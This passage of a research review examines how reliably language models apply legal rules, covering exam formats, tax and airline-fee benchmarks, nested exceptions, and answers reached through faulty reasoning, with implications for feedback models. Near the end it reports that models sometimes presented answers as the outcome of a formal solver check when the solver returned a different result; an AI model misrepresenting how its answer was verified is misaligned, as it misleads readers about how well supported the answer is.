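On this assumption, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 68.6 per cent with four options means that it answered about 58 per cent of the questions correctly without guessing. It should then have scored about 61 per cent with 16 options, but it scored 45 per cent.

Partial knowledge is a better explanation. Five statements that can each be right or wrong have 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations. A question with 32 options lists all of them, so a model has to judge all five statements correctly to choose the right one. With four options, a model can often misjudge a statement and still choose the right combination because it is the closest match.

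Suppose a model judges each statement correctly 81 per cent of the time, makes its mistakes independently, and picks the option that best matches its judgements. It would score about 36 per cent with 32 options, 44 with 16, 56 with 8 and 71 with 4. These scores are close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's, although the imaginary model reasons the same way however many options it has. The fit is looser for some other models. Starting from DeepSeek-V3's score with 32 options, the same method predicts about 52 per cent with 4, but DeepSeek-V3 scored 59.

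The drop shows that scores on questions with few options can hide many mistakes about individual statements, though it doesn't prove that the models were guessing. Such scores can also hide differences between models. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 scored almost the same with four options, but R1, which is trained to reason at length before answering, scored eight points higher with 16.

This matters for feedback models because many of them choose between only two responses. With two options, the imaginary model above would be right about 86 per cent of the time, even though it gets all five statements right in only 36 per cent of questions. Real pairs could be easier or harder. If the two responses are similar and the choice depends on one exception, a mistake about that exception will make the label wrong.

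Newer models still get many 16-option questions wrong. On LEXam's main set of these questions, GPT-5.2 scored 52.5 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 52.4. ChatGPT 5.2 scored at least 88.5 per cent on the bar questions, but those concern American law and have four options, so the gap has several possible causes. Models also did worse when asked which statements were *incorrect*, and reasoning models' scores fell especially sharply. A feedback model may have the same difficulty, since principles often describe what a response should *not* do.

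For comparison with models, a law student and a lawyer with doctoral-level training answered 30 four-option questions. The student scored 60 per cent and the lawyer 80. With only one person at each level, these scores are weak evidence of how models compare with lawyers in general.

### Multiple choice and written papers in India

*Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (Juvekar, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) compared the two formats more directly. It tested models on 6,218 multiple-choice questions from Indian entrance exams for law schools and the judiciary, with the official penalty of a quarter of a mark for each wrong answer. On the entrance exam for postgraduate law courses, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 102.8 marks out of 120, compared with 88.6 for the top candidates. The paper also reports that Gemini beat the top candidates in the exams for judges, but I would put little weight on that because its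 appendix notes that those candidates' marks were never released.

The written test was the 2023 exam for Advocates-on-Record, the only lawyers who may file cases in India's Supreme Court. Five of these advocates marked three papers by Gemini 2.5 Pro and three by the exam's top scorer, without being told which were which. All five gave the human a higher total.

| Grader | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Top candidate |
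|---|---|---|
| 1 | 215.5 | 224.5 |
| 2 | 203.5 | 214.5 |
| 3 | 194 | 244 |
| 4 | 198 | 232 |
| 5 | 203 | 227 |

The gap between Gemini and the human differed by subject. On professional ethics, three of the five graders preferred Gemini. On leading cases, Juvekar and colleagues describe the result as a statistical tie, but only one grader gave equal marks, and the others scored the human 12 to 18 points higher. The leading-cases exam depends heavily on remembering precedents, which a feedback model rarely has to do.

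A more relevant complaint from the graders was that models sometimes named a real and suitable case without explaining how it bore on the question. Guha and colleagues found the same lack of analysis in 2023. The graders also disliked the digressions and generic tone, but the models had been told to be verbose on all three papers. Some graders suspected from the style that they were reading AI answers, so the blinding was imperfect.

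A model that loses to the best candidate of the year could still be better than most lawyers who passed. The study is stronger evidence about the exam formats, because the same model beat top candidates at multiple choice but lost to one when it had to write out its reasoning.

People marked all the written answers in this study, whereas *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested a model as a grader. Researchers had models take the written exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, then gave GPT-4o the answers, the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. GPT-4o awarded 85 points to Bielik, a Polish model, and 90 to Claude, far more than the examining committee did. GPT-4o and the committee differed most on the use of legal provisions and the flow of the logic, which are the parts of an answer closest to rule application.

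### When law professors prefer the AI's answer

The most favourable result for AI comes from a Stanford study, *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Nyarko, Salinas and colleagues, 2026). Sixteen American law professors wrote and answered 40 questions that students in a contracts course might ask, and judged 2,918 pairs of answers without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred the AI answer to the human one in 75.33 per cent of comparisons, and the models did about as well as the best professor. A Reuters report, which beSpacific excerpts under the paper's title, names the AI systems as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM.

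Gemini 2.5 Pro is also the model that lost to the top Indian candidate. The results don't conflict, because the tasks and opponents differed. The professors wrote short explanations for students, while the Indian candidates, who wanted to practise in the country's highest court, had to write long answers with precise citations. In most comparisons, the Stanford models also faced a typical professor rather than the best one.

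According to Reuters, the professors chose the answer that would benefit students most. That is a sensible way to evaluate a tutor, but an answer can win even if some of its steps are wrong. Suppose a student asks about the dealer's promise to Bob. One answer clearly explains why the law protects people who rely on such promises, but wrongly adds that a merchant can be bound for a year. Another states the rule correctly in one sentence without explaining it. A professor could reasonably choose the first, despite its false statement of law, because it teaches more.

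The professors could also flag answers as harmful. They flagged 3.53 per cent of the AI answers and 12.06 per cent of their colleagues', so it is unlikely that the AI answers won by sounding good despite serious errors. But a flag applies to the whole answer, and the professors might not have considered a small mistake in the reasoning harmful enough to flag.

Checking every step would also have been difficult for some questions. In Scottish Legal News' *Invitation to cheat*, Sarath Sanga, a co-author, points out that two opposing legal arguments can both be good. The team wanted to know whether AI could meet the standard lawyers use to judge such arguments. The professors' preferences were consistent enough to suggest that they share a standard.

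A feedback model that compares two responses records the same kind of preference as the professors did. If the principle is about which response would help a student more, that preference may be all the developer needs. If the principle has conditions and exceptions, the developer also needs to know whether the preferred response satisfies them, which a 75 per cent win rate doesn't measure.

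## How reliably do models apply a rule that is given to them in full?

The legal tests most like a feedback model's job include both the rule and the facts in the prompt. A model can still overlook the relevant passage, misread the facts or get the arithmetic wrong, and the more detailed tests are designed to show which of these errors it made.

### Tax law and invented statutes

SARA (the Statutory Reasoning Assessment) is an early test of this kind. It pairs sections of the US federal tax code with invented cases. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) reuses 376 of these cases. In 100 of them, the model calculates how much tax someone owes, and in the other 276 it decides whether a claim about the case follows from the statute. The statute is about 6,100 tokens long (roughly 4,500 words), and a typical case is a few sentences.

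One case concerns Alice, whose father Bob is her dependent. Section 151 gives an exemption of $2,000 for the taxpayer and another $2,000 for each dependent, so Alice's exemptions come to $4,000. A model that fails to recognize Bob as a dependent arrives at $2,000 and therefore gets her tax wrong.

The tax code is public, so a model may have seen these sections in training, and perhaps the SARA cases too. In 2023 Andrew Blair-Stanek and colleagues ruled this out by inventing statutes, which no model could have seen in training. The models in these early studies are long out of date, but later researchers have kept both designs.

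Some older SARA scores are also unusable. LegalBench includes 96 of SARA's tax calculations, and *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) found that LegalBench's scoring program deletes decimal points before reading a number. One model answered $259,487.13 where the key has $259,487, and the program read the answer as nearly $26 million. When Xiao and Cai rescored the same answers with a corrected program, the share marked right rose by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models. The corrected scores are still lenient, because the program accepts any answer within about 10 per cent of the key.

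They also found a yes-or-no SARA question in LegalBench whose prompt leaves out the tax rates needed to answer it. A wrong answer to that question is weak evidence of how well a model applies rules, because the prompt doesn't give the model the whole rule.

### Choosing rules and applying them

*RuleArena* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) contains 816 problems based on 95 real rules. Ten of the rules cover American Airlines' baggage fees, 54 cover player transactions in the NBA (the American basketball league), and 31 cover federal income tax. The rules in a prompt can run to 20,000 tokens. Software generated the airline and tax problems and computed their answers, while people who knew the NBA's rules wrote the basketball problems.

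Zhou and colleagues score a model's choice of rules separately from its application of them. Recall is the share of the necessary rules that the model used. Of the rules it used, precision is the share that were relevant, and application correctness is the share that it applied correctly. Suppose a passenger checks two bags and the second is overweight. The total depends on the fee for the first bag, the fee for the second and the overweight charge. A model that omits the overweight charge but gets both bag fees right has a recall of two thirds, perfect application correctness and a wrong total.

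The table shows the hardest airline problems, with one worked example in the prompt.

| Model (2024) | Necessary rules used | Rules applied correctly | Right total |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.9% | 96.1% | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71.8% | 97.2% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 83.5% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 94.6% | 87.0% | 4% |

Claude made few mistakes with the rules it used but left out more than a quarter of those it needed, while Llama left out very few but made more mistakes with the rules it used. Scoring only the total would not have shown this difference.

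The totals are so much lower than the other scores because a total is right only if every step is right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, then

chance of a right answer after n steps = pⁿ

A model that gets each step right 96 per cent of the time would get all the steps of a 20-step problem right about 44 per cent of the time. A feedback model usually has fewer steps and little arithmetic, so the rule-level scores are a better guide to its work than the totals.

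Solving the basketball problems is more like judging a response against a long constitution, because many of the 54 rules resemble each other and only a few matter in any one case. Without a worked example, o1-preview used about half of the necessary rules on the easiest problems and 42 per cent on the hardest. About a quarter of the rules it did use were irrelevant. These figures are approximate because GPT-4o read each answer to decide which rules the model had used.

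Errors in the answer key also affect the tax results. On one line of the tax form, the taxpayer must subtract one amount from another and enter zero if the result is zero or less. Xiao and Cai found that the program behind the answer key leaves out the instruction to enter zero. In one case it carried forward −$1,090 instead of zero, so the key showed a refund of $387 when the taxpayer owed $703, and a model that followed the form was marked wrong. Correcting this error changed 27 of the 300 tax answers.

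All the models tested in RuleArena date from 2024, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The method is still useful because it can show whether a model overlooked a rule or misapplied it.

### Hard cases in DeonticBench

DeonticBench tests deontic reasoning, which is reasoning about what someone must, may or must not do. It has 6,232 tasks, all with the relevant rules in the prompt. They include the SARA cases, 300 of RuleArena's airline problems, 5,314 yes-or-no questions about state housing law and 242 immigration appeals. Dou and colleagues tried one prompt in which the model answers directly and two in which it translates the rules and facts into Prolog, a programming language for logic, and a computer runs the program. One of the Prolog prompts includes worked examples.

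The paper's summary gives the best results on the hard cases as 44.4 per cent for SARA's tax calculations and 46.6 for housing. The housing figure is a macro-F1 score, which weights performance on the "yes" and "no" cases equally. The detailed results include slightly higher scores of 45.8 for GPT-5.2-Codex on tax and 46.8 for GPT-5.1 on housing.

These scores come from hard cases, which Dou and colleagues picked because models had failed on them. They had o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each attempt every problem twice by writing Prolog. A problem became a candidate if any of the six attempts failed, and people then removed the noisy or ambiguous ones. Random guessing would score about 50 on the housing subset if "yes" and "no" were equally common, so the best score of 46.6 suggests that the selection filled the subset with questions that models tend to get wrong, or that some of the reference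 answers are wrong. The tax subset has only 35 problems, so the 95 per cent confidence interval around its score of 44.4 is wide, running from about 29 to 60.

The 44.4 per cent also comes from o3 writing Prolog, whereas a feedback model normally reasons in words. When models answered directly, the best scores were 41.2 per cent on tax and 32.1 per cent on housing, both from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The analysis of errors is more informative than the headline scores. Dou and colleagues took the hard cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 had failed on every attempt and compared the models' programs with reference programs. The causes differed by subject:

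| Subject | Most common error | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Housing law | Wrong rule | 94–97% |
| Immigration appeals | Wrong rule | 43–77% |
| SARA tax calculations | Right rule, wrong facts | 42–52% |
| Airline fees | Wrong arithmetic or threshold | 75–100% |

The ranges cover the two Prolog prompts. The housing result is surprising because the statutes in the hard cases average only about 590 tokens, so the models had little text to search. In the tax cases, the models often had the right rule but recorded a person's filing status or dependents wrongly. Both kinds of error could easily affect a feedback model, while the airline errors matter much less.

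Some of the reference programs contain errors. According to Xiao and Cai, the one for Alice's case reaches $4,000 by counting Bob twice and leaving Alice out. Dou and colleagues accepted programs that ran cleanly and gave the expected answer, and people checked only a sample, so two mistakes that cancelled out could get through. The models' scores depend on the final answers, so these errors don't change them, but they could matter to anyone who uses the programs as training data.

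Worked examples had large and inconsistent effects. They raised o3's score on the airline problems from 18.5 to 90.8 per cent but lowered its score on the tax calculations from 44.4 to 15.2 per cent. Bai and colleagues gave their feedback model a few worked examples before its task, and these results suggest that the effect of such examples needs to be tested for each kind of principle.

### Isolating one step in OpenExempt

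A model can get the last step of a problem wrong because of a mistake in the first. OpenExempt, a 2026 bankruptcy benchmark, is designed to isolate single failures. Its cases concern exemptions, the rules that let people in bankruptcy keep certain kinds of property from their creditors, often up to a limit. OpenExempt splits the analysis of each case into stages and can give the model the correct answers to earlier stages. If the model then makes a mistake, the cause should be in the stage being tested.

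This works only if the solved steps are right. In one of Xiao and Cai's examples, a debtor has a car worth $8,200. In the solved step, the vehicle exemption protects at most $4,450, but in the final answer key it protects the whole car. The program for the final stage applies the exemption twice, which the benchmark's annotations allow, while the one for the earlier stage applies it only once. A model that relies on the solved step can't reach the expected answer through that exemption.

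The same conflict affects 33 of the 100 records in this part of the benchmark. Xiao and Cai don't say which amount is legally correct. In a controlled version of the task, they found that errors in the supplied steps can change a model's final decision. So a model could lose credit on the affected records because it followed its instructions.

### Five rules among two hundred

*RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models find and apply the relevant rules in a long list. The researchers started with simple "if … then" rules from policy reports, how-to guides, contracts and book summaries. A language model then added conditions, reversals, exceptions and priorities over five rounds, bringing the average rule to about 71 words.

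Each of the 96 test scenarios depends on five rules, and the conclusion from one is often a premise for another. The five rules come from the same kind of document in half of the scenarios and from a mixture in the other half. In the main test, the prompt contains 200 rules, and the model must answer a question and cite the rules it used. The answer score in the table is out of 100 and covers the reasoning as well as the conclusion.

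| Model | Needed rules cited, same kind | Needed rules cited, mixture | Answer score, same kind | Answer score, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.2% | 52.1% | 53.8 | 46.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.4% | 62.5% | 48.1 | 50.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.7% | 59.6% | 44.0 | 36.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.9% | 59.2% | 32.5 | 28.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 60.8% | 45.8% | 31.8 | 27.8 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 48.3% | 39.6% | 27.7 | 33.0 |

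The 11 models failed to cite between 27 per cent (Kimi, on rules of the same kind) and 60 per cent (Doubao, on the mixture) of the rules they needed. They may have applied some of these rules without giving their numbers, which earned no credit for finding them.

Finding the right rules did not guarantee a good answer. Kimi found the most rules in the first half of the test, but its answers scored far below GPT-5.5's. Only about 28 per cent of all answers cited all five needed rules. Of those, 66 per cent misapplied a rule or cited one that didn't belong, and 75 per cent failed to connect the steps properly.

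Yu and colleagues also gave three models only the five rules they needed. MiniMax M2.7 cited 85 per cent of those rules, up from 59 per cent when it had to choose from 200, and its answer score rose from 25 to 41. The long list therefore explains some of the model's difficulty, but its score was still low with only the five rules.

#### A reversed exception

In one scenario, unpaid fees accrue interest unless a written forbearance agreement (the creditor's agreement to hold off for a while) is in effect. The file contains only an email promising to send a draft, so the exception doesn't apply and interest accrues. The model correctly noted that no written agreement existed but concluded that this stopped the interest, reversing the exception. A feedback model that made the same mistake with the invented medicine principle from earlier would treat the lack of a prescription as permission to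 state a dose.

Yu and colleagues don't count how often this particular reversal happens, but they report that models correctly applied rules with exceptions 34.6 per cent of the time on average, the lowest rate of the six rule types. The average was 42.7 per cent for rules that contain a conflict, but only about 36 per cent for reversed conditions and 37 for added conditions, so exceptions were only slightly harder than those two types. These rates also count a rule as a failure if the model never cited it.

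#### A conclusion that goes missing

Another scenario involves a chain of rules about an invention. Under the first rule, there is no need to notify or escalate because someone has corrected a disclosure. That conclusion should affect two later rules, on documenting the invention and amending an agreement. The model got the first conclusion right, but it treated the issue as closed and assessed the later rules without taking that conclusion into account.

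The most widespread weakness in the study was failing to follow the dependencies between rules. Answers earned an average of 14 per cent of the available credit for this, the lowest of the nine parts of the rubric. Average scores also fell as the chains got longer, from 68 for two steps to 40 for three and 31 for four.

A feedback model that judges one response by one short principle seldom needs a chain like this. It might need one when it judges by a long document, for example if one passage defines which requests are legitimate and another sets out what the assistant may do for those requests.

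The absolute scores deserve less weight than these patterns. The rules are more convoluted than most real ones, and a model gets either full credit or none for each part of the rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did the grading, and its scores correlated with those of human graders at 0.76 to 0.84. Yu and colleagues also turned off the models' extended reasoning wherever they could, which probably lowered the scores on long chains.

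### A three-level exception worked by hand

A nested exception is an exception that has its own exception, as in "A is required unless B, unless C." Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested models on rules of this form in *Confidently Wrong*. All three work with Aethis, which sells a competing product, a rule engine that computes answers from rules encoded in advance. They therefore benefit if language models look unreliable, but they published their scenarios and results and reported several findings that weaken their case.

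One of their tests uses an invented law, the Spacecraft Crew Certification Act. Its flight-readiness requirement has four parts:

- **Base rule:** A crew member needs at least 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence.
- **Age exemption:** People aged 60 or over are exempt from the base rule.
- **Orbital limit:** The age exemption does not apply to orbital missions.
- **Veteran override:** Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt, whatever the other provisions say.

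There are therefore three separate ways to pass:

(500 hours **and** a licence) **or** (aged 60 or over **and** not on an orbital mission) **or** 1,000 hours

The first two applicants below come from the benchmark, and the third is an invented contrast.

| Applicant | Base rule | Age exemption | Veteran override | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 59, 1,000 hours, no licence | Fails | Too young | Applies | Passes |
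| Aged 60, 999 hours, licence, orbital | Met | Orbital limit removes it | One hour short | Passes |
| Aged 62, 600 hours, no licence, orbital | Fails | Orbital limit removes it | Too few hours | Fails |

The 59-year-old has enough hours for the base rule but no licence, so she needs an exemption. She is a year too young for the age exemption, so the orbital limit is irrelevant. She still qualifies through the veteran override, which requires at least 1,000 hours, because she has exactly 1,000.

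In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly rejected this applicant in all three runs. GPT-5-mini rejected her in two of three, and GPT-5.4 decided her case correctly every time. Simpson and colleagues conclude that most of the models treated the veteran override as if it depended on age. Such a model can reason correctly until it finds that the age exemption doesn't apply, then go wrong because it doesn't consider the override separately.

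Opus 4.6 rejected the 60-year-old in all three runs, which is a different mistake. He has a licence and far more than 500 hours, so he meets the base rule and needs no exemption. He does lose the age exemption because his mission is orbital, and he is one hour short of the override. Opus 4.6 may have treated the loss of an exemption as a bar to qualifying.

In March, Opus 4.6 got 7 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios wrong. Simpson and colleagues ran each of those seven ten more times, and all 70 answers were wrong, so a majority vote over repeated runs would not have helped. If a feedback model made a mistake this consistently, an assistant trained on its feedback could learn the mistake.

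#### A prompt that caused more errors than it cured

In all seven errors, Opus 4.6 refused an applicant who qualified. Simpson and colleagues tried to fix this with a new prompt that told the model to evaluate each exemption independently and warned it about chains of exceptions. Wrongful refusals fell from seven to four, but wrongful approvals rose from zero to 20, and the model's score fell from 61 out of 68 to 44.

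Some of the new mistakes were elementary. The model approved people with 499 flight hours, people with expired medical certificates, and people on orbital missions who had lost the age exemption. With the same prompt, GPT-5.4 made only one mistake.

This was one prompt, and the 20 wrongful approvals came from one model in March 2026, so other instructions might work better. But the result shows why a developer who corrects a feedback model for overlooking an exception should also test it on cases where that exception doesn't apply.

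### What newer models have overcome

Several of the nested-exception failures disappeared within weeks. In April 2026, Simpson and colleagues repeated the tests with the same prompt and model names. Opus 4.6 now got 67 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios right. GPT-5.4, which had missed two of 58 construction-insurance scenarios in March, got all 58 right, along with 16 new ones. Sonnet 4.6 got slightly worse on the spacecraft scenarios, from 62 right to 60. The newer Claude Opus 4.7 got all 68 right.

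The team attributes these changes to unannounced updates by the developers. That is plausible, but the team's own software may also have contributed. They first reported that GPT-5.3 got 3 of 11 insurance scenarios right, then corrected this to 7 after finding that the software had cut off some answers. They also withdrew a claim that GPT-5.4 did badly with a low reasoning setting, because the model got 11 out of 11 in a new run. Either way, a developer can't assume that a test of a feedback model is still valid just because the model's name hasn't changed.

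Simpson and colleagues tested whether models still made mistakes on harder cases, using 20 more insurance scenarios. GPT-5.4 got all 20 right with the low reasoning setting and 19 with its default setting. Sonnet 4.6 also got 19, and Opus 4.7 got 18. The three runs with errors all missed the same scenario, in which builders damage sound property to reach a defective part. One clause in the policy restores cover for such damage on large projects, but according to the answer key, an earlier condition already rules the claim out. The lead author, who is not a lawyer, wrote the scenarios, and no insurance professional has checked them. Since three of the four runs disagreed with the key on this scenario, the key could be wrong.

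The strongest models therefore no longer fail reliably on three-level exceptions in a short, clear text. The low scores on SARA's tax calculations have also improved, but this depends on tools. *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) put the statute in a file and let models search it and run code. GPT-5.2's score on the hard cases rose from 30 to 60 per cent, above the earlier best of 44.4, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 36 to 54. Some of the gain may come from better arithmetic rather than better reading, because the models could use code for calculations.

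Tools lowered the scores of weaker models. Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, fell from 34 to 11 per cent on the same cases. Some of that drop may come from unfinished runs, since Dou and colleagues marked an answer wrong if the run crashed or took more than ten minutes. Even so, a developer who wants a cheap feedback model can't assume that access to the full document will help it.

The newest models in these studies still had other weaknesses. With its extended reasoning turned off, GPT-5.5 missed almost half of the needed rules in RuleWeaver's mixed scenarios. In Simpson and colleagues' tests on LegalBench, Opus 4.7 got 39 of 47 hearsay cases right and GPT-5.4 got 40, even with the rule in the prompt. Forty-seven cases are too few to rank the models, but both models still made mistakes on a rule with only a few conditions.

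Models also remained sensitive to the prompt. In another LegalBench task, the model decides whether a contract clause is a promise not to sue. With the benchmark's usual worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 answered "yes" to 304 of 308 clauses, although the correct answer was "no" for about half of them. On a subset of 154 clauses, it got 54 per cent right with the examples and 93 per cent right without them, with the same rule and clauses in both versions. A feedback model with this fault could appear to misunderstand its principle when the examples in its prompt were causing the errors.

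Claude Fable 5.1, which is newer than any of these models, still has trouble choosing the right rule. In micro1's tests, it sometimes failed to state the governing rule correctly even when the case file contained the law. However, those files are far longer than a typical feedback prompt.

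## How often is a correct legal conclusion reached through faulty reasoning?

GPT-3.5 correctly found no federal jurisdiction over Sophia's $34,000 claim against Ava, although it stated the rule about parties from different states backwards. The mistake did not change the conclusion because the claim was too small for federal jurisdiction anyway. If Sophia had sued for $134,000, a model that applied the rule as GPT-3.5 stated it would have wrongly concluded that the court could not hear the case.

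A model reaches a correct legal conclusion through faulty reasoning when its final answer is right but at least one supporting statement of law, fact or inference is wrong. Guha and colleagues give an example from Claude-1. Ana, who lives in Texas, buys a bike from David's shop in Louisiana, and the seat explodes just after she rides back across the border. She sues David in Louisiana. Claude-1 answered that the courts there have power over him because he is domiciled in Louisiana and because the claim arises from business he did there. The facts never mention David's domicile, so Claude-1 made up the first ground, but the second is enough to support the answer.

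Guha and colleagues didn't count such answers. A proper count needs someone to mark the conclusion and the steps of the same answer.

### A count from 175 questions

In *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 175 multiple-choice questions from a study guide to American civil procedure. Each prompt included the relevant rules, precedents and exceptions, so the models didn't have to remember the law. The models reasoned step by step and chose an option, and GPT-4o then checked every step for errors.

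The researchers sort faulty steps into three categories. A misinterpretation is a step that misreads or misapplies the law or the situation, or leaves part of it out. A factual hallucination contradicts the facts or invents new ones, as Claude-1 did with David's domicile. An irrelevant premise does not help answer the question, even if it is true. An answer counts towards the error-free reasoning rate only if the chosen option is correct and no step has any of these faults.

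| Model | Conclusion accuracy | Error-free reasoning rate | Right answers with a flagged fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 44.5% | 40% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.5% | 41.7% | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.1% | 13.7% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 41.7% | 21.7% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.1% | 13.1% | 65% |

The last column gives the gap between the other two columns as a share of the right answers. GPT-4o's gap of 29.2 points is about 40 per cent of its right answers.

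The grader found no fault in 78 per cent of GPT-4o's reasoning steps, but a typical answer had five or six steps, and one flagged step was enough to disqualify the whole answer. Mishra and colleagues suggest that much of the reasoning repeated the background in the prompt, and that most of the errors came in the smaller part where the model had to draw its own inferences.

### Did the grader find too many faults?

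The 40 per cent figure depends on GPT-4o's judgement of its own answers. To check some of the results, Mishra and colleagues had four students annotate the other four models' answers to 30 of the questions, but not GPT-4o's. Each answer took 30 to 60 minutes to annotate.

The students found that GPT-4 Turbo reached the right conclusion in 18 answers (60 per cent) and that its reasoning was free of errors in 15 of those (50 per cent of all answers), so about 17 per cent of the right answers had a fault. On all 175 questions, the automatic grader's figure for that share was 42 per cent. The paper's detailed breakdown of the students' annotations differs slightly and suggests the problem is even rarer, with 16 error-free answers and only one right conclusion from false premises.

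Three faulty answers out of 18 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4 to 41 per cent, and the 30 questions may have been unrepresentative. But a direct comparison with the students' marks also suggests that the grader was too severe. It flagged 16 of the 120 steps by GPT-4 Turbo that the students considered sound, and it found fault with 4 of the 16 answers they considered faultless. It did still catch 25 of the 28 faulty steps.

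At the level of whole answers, the grader in this sample wrongly found fault with a quarter of clean answers and caught about 93 per cent of faulty ones. If those rates hold more widely, a reported rate of 42 per cent corresponds to a true rate of roughly 26 per cent. This correction relies heavily on the sample's 16 clean answers, so it shows only how much the grader's mistakes could matter. Another grader might have done much worse. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which the team also tried, accepted only about a fifth of the sound steps in Mistral's answers.

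One of the paper's examples shows a doubtful flag. Marla has moved from Montana to Denver for a two-year course, but she isn't sure she wants to work in the field. If she likes the course, she may stay in Denver to work, and if she doesn't, she may drop out and look for a job there. She is domiciled in Denver if she lives there intending to stay indefinitely, which she does because she has no definite plan to leave.

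The model chose the right option but described Marla's intent as "somewhat ambiguous" in one step. GPT-4o flagged this as a misinterpretation and classified the answer as a right conclusion from false premises. Yet Mishra and colleagues refer to her "ambiguous plans" when they explain why Denver is correct, so the step looks more like a loose description of the facts than a false one.

There are two further reasons for caution. The paper counts a true but irrelevant step as a fault, so an argument can be marked faulty even if everything in it is true. Another table in the paper gives a different figure for GPT-4o's conclusion accuracy, 82.6 per cent, with the same kind of prompt, so even the simpler of the two measures is uncertain.

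In the students' annotations, false premises usually led to a wrong conclusion. This happened in 59 of the 68 answers with false premises across the four models, and in 11 of 12 for GPT-4 Turbo. But according to the automatic grader, the most common fault in the conclusions of GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o was a right conclusion from false premises. The students' result fits better with *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), which found that errors on sub-issues tend to spread to the final order. If that is the usual pattern, a right conclusion is decent evidence of sound reasoning, and the 40 per cent figure is best treated as an upper estimate for a model that is now old.

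### Results for newer models

The best recent figures come from German law. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. German law students learn a four-step method similar to IRAC. They state the rule to examine, define its elements, match the facts to each element (*Subsumtion*, or rule application) and give the result.

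One part of the benchmark has 531 short questions that ask for a yes or no and a justification. GPT-5.4-mini graded the decision and the application separately, so Nagl and colleagues could count the answers that got one right and the other wrong.

| Models | Wrong decision | Right decision, weak application | Wrong decision, sound application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 19.1% | 1.0% | 4.4% |
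| Cheaper closed models | 26.9% | 2.1% | 3.6% |
| Open-weight | 26.7% | 4.2% | 2.8% |

These are percentages of all answers. Among correct decisions alone, about 1 per cent of those from the flagship models and 6 per cent of those from the open-weight models had weak application. This combination was rarer still in the benchmark's published exam cases, where it occurred in only 18 of 6,959 answers.

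These rates are far below those in the 2025 study, but better models are only one possible reason. "Weak" describes the application as a whole, so an answer can contain a false statement and still get a reasonable mark. The flagship rate would probably be higher if one wrong step were enough to make an application count as weak. The grader was also given the correct decision, so it may have scored the reasoning too highly in answers that reached it. Nagl and colleagues compared the grader with human reviewers on longer cases, not on these short questions. For model-written solutions, its scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the reviewers' average.

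Among the flagship models, the opposite failure, a sound application followed by a wrong decision, was more than four times as common. Nagl and colleagues describe both as failures of consistency, in which the answer doesn't match the reasoning. The BusinessMart answer has a similar mismatch, since its reasoning supports California but its conclusion is Texas.

#### How strict should the standard be?

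Even answers that lawyers accept would have faults under a much stricter standard. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) relabelled 400 examples from a dataset of non-disclosure agreements. Each example pairs a contract clause with a statement, and the task is to decide whether the clause supports the statement, contradicts it or leaves the matter open. Under the new labels, a clause supports a statement only if the statement must be true whenever the clause is true.

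In 89 of the 400 examples, the original label was "supports" or "contradicts" but the strict label was "open". For example, one clause covers all information disclosed, whatever "way or form" the disclosure takes. Most lawyers would conclude that confidential information may include something said aloud, but Wang and colleagues say that this needs a further assumption, that speech is one of those forms. Their two annotators disagreed on 19 per cent of examples, mostly about whether a clause supported a statement or left it open.

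So the rate of faulty reasoning depends partly on how much a reasoner is allowed to leave unsaid. Mishra and colleagues have a separate category for correct conclusions drawn from incomplete premises, but their automatic grader could not distinguish these answers from ones with no faults. The students found only one such case in 120 answers, which suggests that they let ordinary assumptions pass.

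Wang and colleagues also had five models translate each clause and statement into formal logic and then state the result a solver (a program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together) would return. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 83.0 per cent of the labels right, compared with 74.5 per cent when the team ran a real solver on the translations. The gap does not measure how often a right answer came from faulty reasoning, because some of the programs written for the solver were defective. But all five models sometimes presented an answer as the outcome of a formal check when the solver gave a different one, so a reader who trusted the format would have thought the answer better supported than it was.

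#### Smaller models

The problem is worse in small models, which matters to a developer looking for a cheap feedback model. *BenGER*'s open-weight models had about four times the rate of its flagship models. Outside law, *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 answers from three models with seven or eight billion parameters, on science questions, arithmetic problems and questions that combine several facts. Depending on the model, 50 to 69 per cent of correct answers had flawed reasoning. Those figures depend on the cut-off chosen for a reasoning-quality score, but they are close to the 65 and 70 per cent that Mishra and colleagues reported, using their grader, for the two small models in their study.

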